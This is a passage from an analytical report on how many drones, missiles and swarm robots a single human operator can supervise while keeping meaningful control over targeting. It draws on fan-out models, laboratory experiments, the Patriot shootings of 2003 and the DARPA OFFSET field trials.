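The rate of one target every ten minutes and the decision times are illustrative, not measured. In a quiet area, a drone might search for hours without flagging anything, so one person could study every target flagged by a large group of drones. Over a crowded road, the same group could overwhelm several people. Software that flags many false targets would also use up the operator's time, even if the operator rejected them all.

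The crews of American Patriot air-defence missiles had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement during the Iraq war, more than three times as long as the operator with 100 drones. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes how a Patriot system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often incorrect, and the crews lacked training, so shortage of time was not the only cause, although operators need extra time when a display is wrong.

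The averages in the table also don't show what happens when requests arrive together. Nine drones with 45-second decisions keep the operator busy for 67.5% of the time. If their requests came evenly, one every 67 seconds, none would be delayed. But drones searching the same area may all find the same convoy. If all nine send a request at once, the operator starts on the ninth after six minutes, by which time a lorry driving at 60 km/h has moved 6 km. The picture attached to the request will be badly out of date unless the drone has kept following the lorry.

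Even without a convoy, requests will bunch up by chance. If they arrive at random and each decision takes exactly 45 seconds, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 47 seconds with nine drones. With twelve drones, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is about 3 minutes 20 seconds, roughly four times as long. The operator can shorten the queue only by spending less time on each target or leaving some requests unanswered.

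If the operator answers slowly under management by consent, the army may lose the target, but nobody dies because of the delay. Under management by exception, the drone strikes when the veto period ends. If nine 30-second veto periods begin at once and the operator needs 45 seconds to assess a target, all nine expire before the operator has assessed the first target. In this case, management by exception will look efficient in a model that counts waiting as a loss, because the drones strike without waiting for the operator.

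### Which decisions software takes over

In both formulas, one operator can supervise more drones if the drones can manage alone for longer or need less attention each time. In the basic formula, the number of drones rises from 11 to 100 if neglect time increases from 10 minutes to 99 or interaction time falls from 60 seconds to 6. Neglect time and interaction time don't show which decisions the operator has given up.

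Suppose the one minute of interaction consists of 30 seconds planning the drone's route and 30 seconds judging its target. If software takes over either task, interaction time falls to 30 seconds and fan-out rises to 21. A maker could therefore truthfully advertise a ratio of 21 to 1 whether a person still judges every target or only plans routes for drones that choose their own targets.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues give a better basis for telling these cases apart. They compared earlier simulation studies and rated separately how much software did in flying the vehicle, navigating it and managing the mission, which includes decisions about targets. Software handled the basic flying in every study. The other ratings varied:

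| What the operator supervised | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, basic version | Person | Person | 1 |
| Small drones with autopilot | Software, with consent | Person | 2 |
| Uncrewed aircraft, two studies | Software, with consent or sometimes a veto | Software, with consent | 4 |
| Armed aircraft attacking air defences | Software, with consent | Software offers one or more options | 5 |
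| Munitions searching a wide area | Software alone | Software, with consent or a veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Software alone | Software, with consent | 12 |
| Airliners, in air traffic control | Software, with a veto | Not applicable | 11 |

According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, capacity rises from four or five vehicles to between 8 and 12 only when management by exception is used for either navigation or the mission. In their ratings, the operator with twelve Tomahawks still had to consent to the software's proposals about the mission, and the software had complete control only of flying and navigation. Removing a person from navigation may therefore bring most of the gain in numbers without removing the person from decisions about targets.

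This evidence is suggestive at best. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the ratings afterwards to studies designed to answer other questions, and most of those studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. The missiles and search munitions also travel fast and don't come back, which leaves little time or fuel for a person to intervene. One operator may have been able to supervise so many of them partly because there was less the operator could do.

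Operators can also give up decisions without anyone changing the software's settings. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six professional pilots supervise up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, using a three-dimensional map in a headset. The pilots kept track of 5 to 10 drones, but with more they began to react only to problems and alerts. A weapons operator who works this way may never look at a target unless the software marks it as doubtful, even if the rules require approval for every strike.

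### Commanding a swarm as one unit

In the models described so far, each additional drone needs some individual attention. An operator can avoid this by giving orders to a swarm as a group. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* describes a class of systems labelled O(1), a notation from computer science for a task that doesn't take more work as the number of items grows. In a fixed formation, for example, a person steers one robot and the others keep their places around it, so steering a hundred robots takes the person no longer than steering ten.

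*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on offensive robot swarms, expresses the same idea in terms of fan-out. It mentions earlier work in which one operator could command 8 to 12 robots, and explains that sending one command to many robots divides the interaction time among them. If an order takes a minute to prepare and goes to 100 drones, the interaction time is 0.6 seconds per drone. With a neglect time of 10 minutes, the basic formula then gives a fan-out of 1,001. This shows that the operator's time no longer limits the size of the group, although the figure would be absurd as a forecast.

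Some experiments support this. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which people directed swarms to search for and collect things. In one, the number of instructions didn't change significantly with the size of the swarm. In another, people controlled the swarm through a leader that the others followed, a "predator" that they fled from, or a member that influenced the group. The predator method took more effort than the other two, but with each method workload stayed about the same as the swarm grew. However, mistakes matter much less when collecting things in a simulation than when attacking them. In a field trial, one person could supervise 100 robots of different types, but *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, reports that the operator's workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

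The saving also applies only to orders for the whole group. One order can send 100 drones to search a valley, but if they find 100 possible targets and the operator has to approve each one, the 4.2 seconds from the table apply again, however easy the swarm is to steer. Workload becomes nearly independent of swarm size only if the operator authorises the mission as a whole instead of approving individual targets.

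The operator then sees much less of what each drone is doing. According to *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), a swarm's behaviour comes from each robot's reactions to its neighbours and surroundings. An order to search a valley therefore doesn't specify which drone will look behind which house. To show how a swarm is doing, engineers can use measures like those listed by Hussein and colleagues: how closely the drones keep together, where the centre of the group is, how accurately it follows its intended path, and how many stragglers it has. These may be good guides to whether the drones are working as a swarm, but all of them could look normal while one drone approaches a bus that its software has mistaken for a military vehicle.

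Kolling and colleagues' reasons for keeping an operator include that a person can spot shortcomings in the software, may have information the robots lack, and can pass on a change in the mission's aims. An operator can still change the mission while watching a display of the whole group. But to catch the mistake about the bus, the operator needs to see the view from that particular drone at the right moment, and needs a reason to look at it. After a long run of successes, the operator may have no such reason. Hussein and colleagues warn that someone who has seen a swarm perform well is unlikely to detect a later failure.

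Intervening can also be difficult, because a swarm needs time to settle after an instruction, and another one given too soon can make its behaviour worse. Researchers call this "neglect benevolence", because the swarm benefits when the operator leaves it alone for a while. An order to abandon all attacks might avoid the problem if every drone can obey it separately. But an operator who can only stop the whole swarm has to give up the mission to stop one drone, and may hesitate when the evidence is unclear. Barca, in *A review of human swarm interaction*, still describes meaningful human control over swarms as a significant challenge.

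### What the models count as good performance

Simple fan-out models assume identical vehicles that work independently. An operator supervising a mix of scout and attack drones would have to switch between different displays and tasks, which probably lowers capacity. If drones have to act together, the operator can't leave one alone while attending to another that depends on it. The models also assume that the operator works alone, but Cummings, Bruni and colleagues point out that operators are part of larger teams. If a colleague takes over navigation, one operator can supervise more drones without any increase in the number of drones per team member.

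The choice of performance measure matters more for human control. Olsen and Goodrich allow any measure suited to the task, and suggest that an assault might be measured by targets destroyed and losses taken. By that standard, a drone that destroys the right target without a person considering it has performed perfectly, because the measure doesn't include whether anyone had the information and time to judge the attack.

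Some studies count wrong strikes against performance, but not in the way the law would treat them. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, give a fuller account of the twelve-person experiment. During the missions, operators received messages, with an audible alert, not to destroy certain targets. The aircraft still destroyed such targets in eight of about 60 opportunities, seven of them in the busier sessions. The version with the 30-second veto had the best average score. Mitchell and colleagues also associate it with more wrong strikes, but the difference between versions was far from statistically significant, so these results can't show that the veto caused the increase.

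The score subtracted points for wrong strikes and added points for correct ones. That is reasonable for comparing software, but it means an operator could offset a forbidden strike by destroying enough permitted targets. The law of armed conflict doesn't allow one attack to offset another. If an operator attacks a bus without taking the required care to verify what it is, hitting three radars afterwards doesn't make that attack lawful.

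Researchers could use the same formulas with a stricter definition of acceptable performance, one that requires a person to have enough information and time to consider each target before the strike. Neglect time would then end whenever a drone found a possible target, and any strike that nobody had considered would count as a failure. Automating navigation would still raise fan-out under that definition, but automating target approval would not.

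## Laboratory experiments on operators with several weapons

Fan-out formulas predict how many drones an operator can keep working. Researchers have also measured how well people control simulated weapons. In the experiment most relevant to long-range weapons, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain gave 42 US Navy personnel control of 8, 12 or 16 simulated cruise missiles already in flight to their targets.

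### Redirecting missiles in flight

The missile was the Tactical Tomahawk, then the newest version of a weapon that the US Navy can fire at targets more than 1,000 miles (1,600 km) away. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, explains that nobody could change the course of earlier Tomahawks after launch, but an operator could redirect the new version to a different target in mid-flight. At a typical cruising speed of about 550 miles an hour, a missile takes nearly two hours to cover 1,000 miles. Redirection therefore gives people some power to intervene during a long period when they previously had none.

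Each operator worked at two screens. One showed the missiles and targets on a map, along with launch times, expected times of impact and remaining fuel. The other had a chat box and a "decision matrix", a display of which missiles the operator could redirect, now or later. The missiles flew themselves. The operator's main job was to redirect one when the situation changed, following rules of engagement and orders from superiors. A new target appeared every four minutes in the slower condition and every two minutes in the faster one.

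Operators also answered questions through the chat box, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time. Cummings measured workload by the speed of the replies, and used their accuracy to measure situation awareness, or knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

Operators with 16 missiles did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had significantly worse situation awareness. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, reports this drop at both the slow and the fast pace. No operator had 13, 14 or 15 missiles, so the experiment shows only that performance fell somewhere above 12. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline with 17 aircraft, compared with 10 or 11.

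Cummings and Guerlain's results also supported the view that performance drops significantly once utilisation, the share of time an operator is busy, exceeds 70%. The researchers suggested that planners could use this threshold to decide how many people other systems need. It should carry over to other weapons better than the number of missiles does, because four missiles that need frequent attention may keep an operator busier than sixteen that seldom need it.

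A second experiment casts doubt on the limit of 16. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, tested 42 students at the University of Virginia with the same three numbers of missiles, with and without the decision matrix. The matrix helped, but the results did not confirm the earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance. The students may have differed from the Navy personnel in some way that mattered, or the effect may be smaller than it first appeared. Because the limit of 16 is one result from one task, an army would be unwise to rely on it to treat 12 as a safe number.

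Cummings also noticed, though she had not set out to study it, that many operators answered all their messages before turning to an urgent missile. The experimenters had repeatedly told them that redirecting missiles came first and answering questions came last. Operators who were still answering a question ten seconds after an alert had lower overall scores than those who weren't. The correlation was −0.29, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores, and she describes the analysis as exploratory. The finding still matters for human control, because utilisation measures how busy an operator is, whether with a target or with chat.

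Cummings found no significant difference in operators' situation awareness between quiet and busy periods. She suggests that the chat box questions used to measure it may have been too insensitive to detect a difference, or that answering them may have caused some operators to lose track of the missiles.

A larger limitation, for anyone interested in targets, is that the example questions Cummings gives are about missiles and schedules: when the last missile would hit, which missile could reach a target soonest, how many targets still lacked the required number of missiles. An operator could answer all of them correctly without knowing that there was a school next to one of the targets. The operators also didn't have to identify anything on video. If people struggle with 16 missiles when the rules and their superiors have largely settled what the targets are, they would probably struggle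 with fewer if they also had to work out whether a truck was military.

### Approval and veto with up to four aircraft

Other experiments gave operators fewer weapons and varied how much the software did. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* summarises work from 2002 and 2004 in which Ruff and colleagues had people search for targets with up to four simulated aircraft. The researchers compared management by consent, management by exception (the veto arrangement) and manual control.

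Operators performed best with management by consent, and they also rated their situation awareness highest and trusted the software most. Ruff and colleagues also varied how reliable the software's advice was. When the advice was less reliable, trust fell as the number of aircraft rose, but trust improved when operators took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

This conflicts with the twelve-person experiment described earlier, in which the version with a 30-second veto had the best average score. The difference probably comes from the tasks rather than the number of aircraft, because those operators also had four aircraft. In the twelve-person experiment, the software attacked targets already in the mission plan, and much of the operator's work was coping with schedule changes. Requiring approval in that situation takes time and may catch few mistakes. In Ruff and colleagues'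 experiments, the software's advice was sometimes poor, so approval gave the operator a chance to stop an error.

*Automation Architecture* reports that performance under management by consent can fall dramatically when operators get busier, because every proposal has to wait for their approval. An army that tests its software on a quiet day may therefore conclude that one person can approve every target, then find that waiting for approvals causes delays on a busy day. It may then be tempted to let the software act unless the operator vetoes it, even though a busy operator is least able to use a veto.

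Later work by Cummings and colleagues, also summarised in *Automation Architecture*, tested operators controlling several armed aircraft in attacks on air defences. Under a light workload, operators did well whatever help the software gave them. Under a heavy workload they did worse, and a model based on the experiment predicted the best results with two to four aircraft and a significant decline beyond about five. The model's measure of performance included fuel, delays and missed targets but apparently not strikes on the wrong target, so the best number of aircraft for careful targeting might be lower.

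### Accepting proposals that are usually right

Dunlap and colleagues looked at wrong strikes. In their system, armed aircraft proposed plans that included targets and routes, and the operator could accept a plan, reject it or submit another. They tested the system with four, six and eight aircraft in increasingly complex surroundings.

*Automation Architecture* quotes researchers who found operators "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals" in one experiment. With more automation, operators destroyed more "no-targets", objects they should have left alone. *Automation Architecture* does not say how many people took part or how much the error rate rose, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Dunlap and colleagues limited their final design to four aircraft per operator.

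These operators would usually be classed as in the loop throughout, but their approval became less useful because the software was good enough that they had stopped expecting it to be wrong. The missile experiment that Sharkey cites against relying on approval suggests the same effect.

The Patriot shootings during the invasion of Iraq show how much worse this can get when time is short. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado in friendly airspace. Two days later, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery's radar after receiving a warning that a hostile radar was targeting him. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to base.

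Cummings and colleagues explain that a Patriot operator must approve each launch in one mode and can only veto it in another. Crews usually left the system in the veto mode, which gave them 15 seconds to stop a launch. When batteries stood close together, false targets could appear on a crew's screen. The US Army later admitted that procedures for the automatic mode were unclear and that operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking.

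*Automation Architecture* presents the shootings as automation bias in a real war. The evidence fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that a crew with 15 seconds to veto a launch had no way of finding out that the computer was wrong. Cummings and colleagues themselves write that 15 seconds was too short to sort out false targets or to check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. An army could train operators to be more sceptical, which may reduce automation bias, but a sceptical operator with false information and 15 seconds to decide is still likely to get it wrong.

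The Patriot crews' case shows that too little time and a bad display can make human control fail even when an operator has only one system to watch. An operator with ten drones could face the same conditions because several requests arrive together.

### Search munitions

The most reassuring results come from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In *Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions*, Carretta, Warfield and Patzek (2009) tested a planned weapon that a larger aircraft would release in groups to search for ground targets. Twelve men, all civilian or military employees at an air force base, each controlled 4, 8 and 16 simulated munitions. They looked for targets on a laptop map, and a poster of still images beside it helped them recognise what they saw.

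In the manual mode, the operator assigned and authorised each munition separately. In the cooperative mode, software coordinated the munitions to arrive together, but they attacked only after the operator had authorised all the targets. Each man completed nine test trials with every combination of mode and number.

| Munitions | Mode | Average hits on high-priority targets | Planning time | Planning time per munition | Workload, out of 100 |
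|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Manual | 3.3 | 39 s | 9.9 s | 29 |
| 4 | Cooperative | 3.3 | 22 s | 5.6 s | 14 |
| 8 | Manual | 6.6 | 61 s | 7.7 s | 39 |
| 8 | Cooperative | 6.7 | 36 s | 4.5 s | 15 |
| 16 | Manual | 12.5 | 105 s | 6.6 s | 51 |
| 16 | Cooperative | 12.3 | 70 s | 4.4 s | 21 |

(Carretta and colleagues print no unit for the planning times, but only seconds would fit an experiment of this length.)

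The software roughly halved the operators' workload without reducing the number of hits. Operators reached nearly all the targets even with 16 munitions under manual control, and they made only two false alarms across all the trials. These results are evidence that one person can direct 16 weapons without attacking the wrong targets, at least when the intended targets are easy to recognise.

The experiment is much less informative about harm. Twelve men completed nine trials of each of six combinations, and there were two errors in about 650 trials. That leaves almost nothing to compare, and Carretta and colleagues didn't try to analyse the errors. If the pictures had been ambiguous, operators might have made many fewer errors with four munitions than with sixteen, or the same number.

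The planning times, measured from the selection of the first target to the decision to authorise or cancel the attack, suggest why ambiguity would matter. With 16 munitions and the software's help, the operators spent 4.4 seconds planning for each munition. That is long enough to match a vehicle to a poster, but not to watch a truck and see whether the people around it are loading rifles or farm tools. The operators felt no need for more time, since they rated their confidence at 4.75 out of 5 on average, and in this task their confidence was justified.

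The cooperative mode also took longer, a drawback that the hit rate doesn't reflect. Some munitions took longer routes so that all of them would arrive together. With 16 munitions, an average of 148 seconds passed between authorisation and the last strike, compared with 75 seconds under manual control. Approvals were therefore older when the weapons arrived, much as they are after a longer flight.

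*Automation Architecture* also covers an earlier estimate by Lewis and colleagues that one person could control at most eight search munitions. The estimate assumed that the munitions would detect targets and decide among themselves which would attack, without human help. Carretta and colleagues' operators handled twice as many munitions while still designating the targets themselves.

### When the number of drones changes

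In most of these experiments, an operator had a fixed number of vehicles. But a group of one-way attack drones shrinks with every strike and may grow when a colleague hands over more. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching the swarm.

In two online studies, 34 people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. Someone who guessed would be right about a quarter of the time. In the first study, 16 people watched 4 to 20 drones at a time, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people watched 8 to 24, and the number could change by as many as 16.

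Small changes in the number of drones made little difference to accuracy. When the number changed by eight or more, accuracy fell after an increase and improved after a decrease, compared with clips that showed the same number of drones but followed no change. After a small decrease, people reported as much effort as they normally did for a group of that size, or more, as though they were still recovering from the larger group. After a small increase, they reported the same effort or less. Neither effect on reported effort appeared after large changes.

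Hunt and colleagues interpret this as a mental "reset" and say it supports their third hypothesis. But that hypothesis, as first stated, was that workload would differ more from normal after larger changes, and the measured differences got smaller. Participants described feeling stressed or panicked by sudden increases, so some kind of shock is plausible. The reset is still a guess, because the study had so few participants and used averages and error bars instead of significance tests.

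The fall in accuracy after a large increase is the result most relevant to weapons, because an operator who takes over eight extra drones may be least accurate just when those drones are bringing unfamiliar targets. However, the participants in this experiment did not judge targets. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could do most of the kind of monitoring they did, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with new problems.

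### How far the simulations bear on real targets

In a simulation, the experimenter decides beforehand which objects are targets. This lets the experimenter count errors, but it removes much of the difficulty. A real operator may have to decide from an unclear picture whether people are fighters, and may never learn whether the decision was right. None of these experiments reports how well operators judged proportionality.

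In the missile experiment, the operator chose a missile for a target, and in the search-munition experiment, the operator recognised a target from a picture. Neither task included a judgement about civilians, which is the slow part of the job. Adding it would increase the time for each decision and so reduce the number of weapons that one person could handle at the same standard. The published numbers are therefore more likely to be too high than too low if a person is to consider every strike properly.

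In other ways, real operators may do better than people in experiments. Armed forces can train them for months, and they may have an intelligence analyst or a lawyer to consult. People may also take more care when a mistake would kill someone than when it only lowers a score. But operators may be frightened, tired or under pressure from a unit waiting for the strike, and it's hard to say which of these factors would matter most.

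Real operations also differ from experiments in their long quiet periods. A drone may search for hours before it finds anything, whereas an experiment that lasts an afternoon has to give its volunteers something to respond to. Cummings notes that situation awareness can fall through boredom and complacency as well as overload, so keeping utilisation below 70% doesn't guarantee that the operator is paying attention. An operator who has had nothing to do for hours may be as poorly prepared for a sudden decision as one who is overloaded.

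The comparisons between conditions probably carry over to real operations better than the absolute numbers do. Controlling 16 missiles is probably harder than controlling 8 at sea as well as in a simulator, and people probably stop checking reliable software when the targets are real too. The Patriot shootings support the second point. The exact point at which control breaks down is less certain, since even two experiments on the same missiles produced different estimates of it.

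### What better software changes

Apart from Hunt and colleagues' study, these experiments date from 2002 to 2009. Software has since become much better at recognising objects, so a modern operator might well handle more weapons than the volunteers did. Whether that operator would also have more control over them depends on which part of the work the software takes over.

In the older experiments, the decision matrix made it easier for operators to choose between missiles. Coordinating software reduced the workload of the search-munition operators but still left them to approve targets. Such help frees time that operators can spend examining targets, so it can increase both their capacity and their control, as long as commanders don't use all of that time to add more drones.

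Automation does have limits. *Automation Architecture* also reviews work by Dixon and colleagues, who suggested that reliable automation could let one person fully control two small drones. But performance still fell as workload rose, even when the automation was perfectly reliable. Simpler displays have a drawback as well. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for a missile-planning task and report that military users found the detailed one too much work, while the graphical one showed too little for them to fully understand the problem. An operator could handle more targets with the graphical display but would understand each of them less well.

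Software that proposes targets is different because its reliability affects how carefully people check it. Suppose it is wrong in 5 of every 100 proposals, and an operator who expects mistakes catches four of them, so one wrong strike gets through. A better version is wrong only once in 100 proposals, but the operator has got used to approving everything and misses that mistake, so one wrong strike still gets through. If the army then gives the operator enough drones to produce ten times as many proposals, ten wrong strikes get through in the time that one did before.

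Better software also weakens the incentive to check. At 45 seconds per proposal, even an operator who catches every mistake finds one about every 15 minutes on average with the older software, and every 75 minutes with the better software. Few people would keep checking as carefully for so little result, particularly with a queue building up.

These figures are invented. An operator who stays alert would make the better software safer overall. Accurate software may also make fewer mistakes than a tired person with a shaky video feed. If so, approving its proposals without much thought could harm fewer civilians than careful human targeting. That is a serious argument for relying on the software, but it doesn't show that the operator controls the strikes, because the good results would come from the software and would be much the same without the operator.

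Armed forces could measure how much an operator's approval contributes by adding deliberately wrong target proposals to training sessions and counting how many the operator rejects. Airports similarly insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that baggage screeners examine. If operators with four drones caught most of the planted errors and operators with twelve caught few, the higher ratio would have reduced human control, regardless of how many correct targets the operators hit.

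## Field trials and public demonstrations of one-operator swarms

Field trials have put one person in charge of far more machines than the laboratory experiments did. The best-documented trials were part of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Between 2018 and 2021, two teams of contractors tested increasingly large groups of small robots at sites that included mock towns where the US Army trains for urban combat. Both teams reported that one person directed more than a hundred robots during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

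These trials included many problems that a simulator leaves out, such as wind, flat batteries and failing radio links. But targets were much easier to identify than they would be in a war.

### One commander in a headset

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the final exercise of the team led by Raytheon BBN, of which Adams was a member. The robots were quadcopters and small wheeled rovers that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. The team used up to 139 aerial and 44 ground robots, plus up to 100 simulated ones that looked much like the real ones to the person in charge.

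That person, the "swarm commander", worked in an upstairs room without a view of the robots. A virtual-reality headset showed the commander a three-dimensional model of the town, with icons for the robots and what they had found. The team planned the mission beforehand, and the commander started each phase with a signal. The commander could also choose a ready-made "tactic", such as surveying the outside of a building, and point to the building. Software could then pick suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

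Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood for fighters, civilians, bombs and useful information. When a robot's camera read a tag, software looked up the tag's number in a table to find what it represented and triggered any response the robot had to make. Some tags had a Bluetooth transmitter. A robot could "neutralise" a hostile tag by getting close enough to exchange signals with it, and some hostile tags could neutralise the robot first.

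### How many robots the commander directed

The figures of 139 and 44 are the highest for each type of robot, and no recorded shift reached both. The clearest test of a single commander came on 16 November, in front of a large group of official visitors. The team had 91 real robots ready, and the commander deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated robots, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. At least 12 of the 103 must have been simulated, and the 103 were not necessarily all moving at the same time.

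The next day, the team planned to use 118 real robots with one commander, but radio failures prevented this. The commander did have more than 100 simulated vehicles working at once. On 18 November, the team placed 140 real robots in the launch area, but two commanders shared them. Oregon State University writes that the project deployed up to 250 vehicles simultaneously. The records of the final exercise don't show any one commander with that many.

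Even so, 74 real robots in 35 minutes is far more than the four or five aircraft that operators could handle in most of the laboratory experiments. The simulated robots are weaker evidence because they never blocked each other or needed a new battery, so the commander had fewer problems to solve.

### How hard the commander worked

Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Scores of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates over twelve shifts, 377 reached that level. Adams and colleagues give this as 3.2%, although 377 is 3.1% of the total. They may have divided by the number of normal estimates. The commanders spent about half an hour in overload altogether.

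That half hour was spread unevenly. While the visitors watched on 16 November, 16% of the estimates showed overload, as the commander launched robots and tried to clear traffic jams above the launch area. The longest overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander worked out which robots were still active and which needed batteries.

The longest such period of the exercise, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came the next day during network and software problems, when the commander had only 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, with more than 100 simulated vehicles active, the workload estimates mostly stayed normal. Technical trouble apparently raised workload more than the number of vehicles did, as one would expect when a single order can go to many robots.

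This is less reassuring for armed drones, because the overload could come just when the drones are finding targets, and several 30-second veto periods could run out while it lasts.

The 3% figure also has a serious gap, because the researchers couldn't measure visual workload. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so they used an average from an existing model of a person supervising a single aircraft. This part of the estimate stayed the same whether the commander was looking at ten icons or a hundred. One commander thought vision contributed more to workload than anything else and gave it a weight of 35%.

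Speech data was also missing from several shifts, and the noise meter kept failing, so the researchers filled the gaps with estimates. The algorithm probably overestimated the commander's physical effort, because it counted increases in heart rate and breathing caused by stress as exertion. The true share of time in overload could be higher or lower than 3%.

Only two people served as commanders. Both were developers who had joined the project in October 2017, and they used the headset interface for three to eight hours a week. Their results show what experts can do with a system they helped build. A soldier with a few weeks of training might find the swarm much harder to command, especially when the software fails.

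### When the commander had to choose individual robots

One commander described feeling "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose robots and the commander had to select them one by one. Once, the commander was told to launch only the simulated quadcopters from an area that also contained real ones. Launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew.

This is the closest that anything Adams and colleagues describe comes to the pressure of a real targeting decision. The commander had to tell similar-looking objects apart, and a mistake could have hurt somebody. Giving one order to a large group didn't help, because the commander had to decide which members to leave out. Both commanders found individual selection tedious or a source of extra work, and one called it "error prone".

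The commander didn't always decide what the swarm should do either. Another team member was responsible for choosing the mission plan and tactics, and might tell the commander to survey a particular building. Both commanders said talking to colleagues added to their workload. One mentioned a colleague who switched rapidly between asking for information and for new tasks.

Other people kept the robots running. They watched for safety problems in the town, operated the software that passed on the commander's orders, and changed the aircraft's batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. One person walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive "neutralised" aircraft. The commander's achievement was real, but the description "one person and a hundred robots" leaves out most of the people who made it possible.

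### What the commander could see and stop

The designers assumed that the commander would be near the fighting and have reliable links with little delay, but in the trial the links sometimes failed or lagged. A robot needed a clear line to the base station, so it could lose contact behind a building and always lost it inside one. At one point, the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date. One commander said, "We were flying blind," but the team kept assigning tasks.

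A more serious failure came on 17 November, in gusts of 28 miles an hour. The commander started the mission plan at 13:31, and older-model quadcopters began to fall out of the sky almost immediately. The headset was not receiving the robots' positions, and the commander could not issue new orders until the team fixed this. The commander began ordering the older quadcopters back at 13:37.

The commander knew something was wrong, and colleagues were asking for a recall, but the commander had no way to order one. An attack drone flying at 180 km/h would cover 18 km in six minutes. The town at Fort Campbell was only about 300 metres across, so long range did not cause these failures. A swarm operating tens of kilometres away would need a much better network to give its commander even the same ability to intervene.

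The commander also had no live video to help identify what the robots had found. The team had tried video in earlier exercises, but it was of little use outdoors because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots often lost contact. Indoors, no link was available to carry it. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would increase workload.

The commander hardly needed video because printed tags determined what was hostile, and the software only had to read them correctly. In a war, software might label a person carrying a rake as a person carrying a rifle, and the commander would need a picture and time to study it to notice the mistake. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that software recognising real objects would probably make more errors, which might increase the commander's workload, but say the size of the effect is a matter for speculation.

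Their paper answers the question in its title with "Yes!", which is fair if "supervise" means sending robots to places and keeping the mission going. Adams was more cautious about delivery drones in The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*. She called the work a first step towards collecting more data, not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

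### RISE: 174 robots and a divided team

The second OFFSET team, from Northrop Grumman, put more robots under one operator, who used a laptop and a mouse. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, the operator used the team's system, RISE, to control 174 real robots at Fort Campbell, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

The operator gave orders by drawing on a map. In one opening plan, three fixed-wing aircraft scanned a large area. A minute later, quadcopters began scanning three smaller areas, and a minute after that, rovers set off for two zones in the north of the town. Deploying every available robot took nine tactics.

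The engineers had designed RISE this way because their review of earlier systems showed that operators could not effectively command more than a handful of platforms individually. Their own trial showed that an operator can direct far more robots by not commanding each one separately, but it did not test the limit on individual command.

The operator was not in charge of the mission. A separate swarm commander set the objectives, followed what the robots found and decided what to do next. The operator turned those decisions into tactics and made recommendations. A "health engineer" monitored the robots and the network, and a field operations officer managed the launch and recovery of robots with eight or nine helpers. The operator ratio depends on which of these people one counts:

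| People counted | Robots per person |
|---|---|
| Operator | 174 |
| Operator and commander | 87 |
| Operator, commander and health engineer | 58 |
| Everyone above, the field operations officer and field staff | About 14 |

The last figure would probably improve with better hardware, since many of the field staff were there because the robots were experimental and their batteries ran down quickly. The other roles may be harder to remove. The team writes that each role carried as much responsibility as one person could handle without being overloaded. If so, directing the swarm and deciding what it should do each required one person's full attention, even without real targets.

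Dividing those jobs could improve human control, because the commander can think about a target without also steering. But all 174 robots still had only one commander. If every robot had found a target that needed approval, a second person at the controls would not have shortened the commander's queue.

RISE also did little attacking. The mission had four phases, from reconnaissance to seizing parts of the town, and the team took part mainly in the first. The rovers could not determine their positions precisely enough to enter buildings on their own, and attempts to engage hostile tags often failed for similar reasons. The figure of 174 therefore comes mostly from a search. The engineers believed that the operator understood the situation well enough, but they report no measurements of this and recommend a proper user study once they have developed better tactics.

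RISE had a backup that the other team's commander could have used on 17 November. The operator could make all the aircraft land immediately through a separate emergency radio channel, and so had some power to intervene even if the main network failed.

### CODE and the loss of communications

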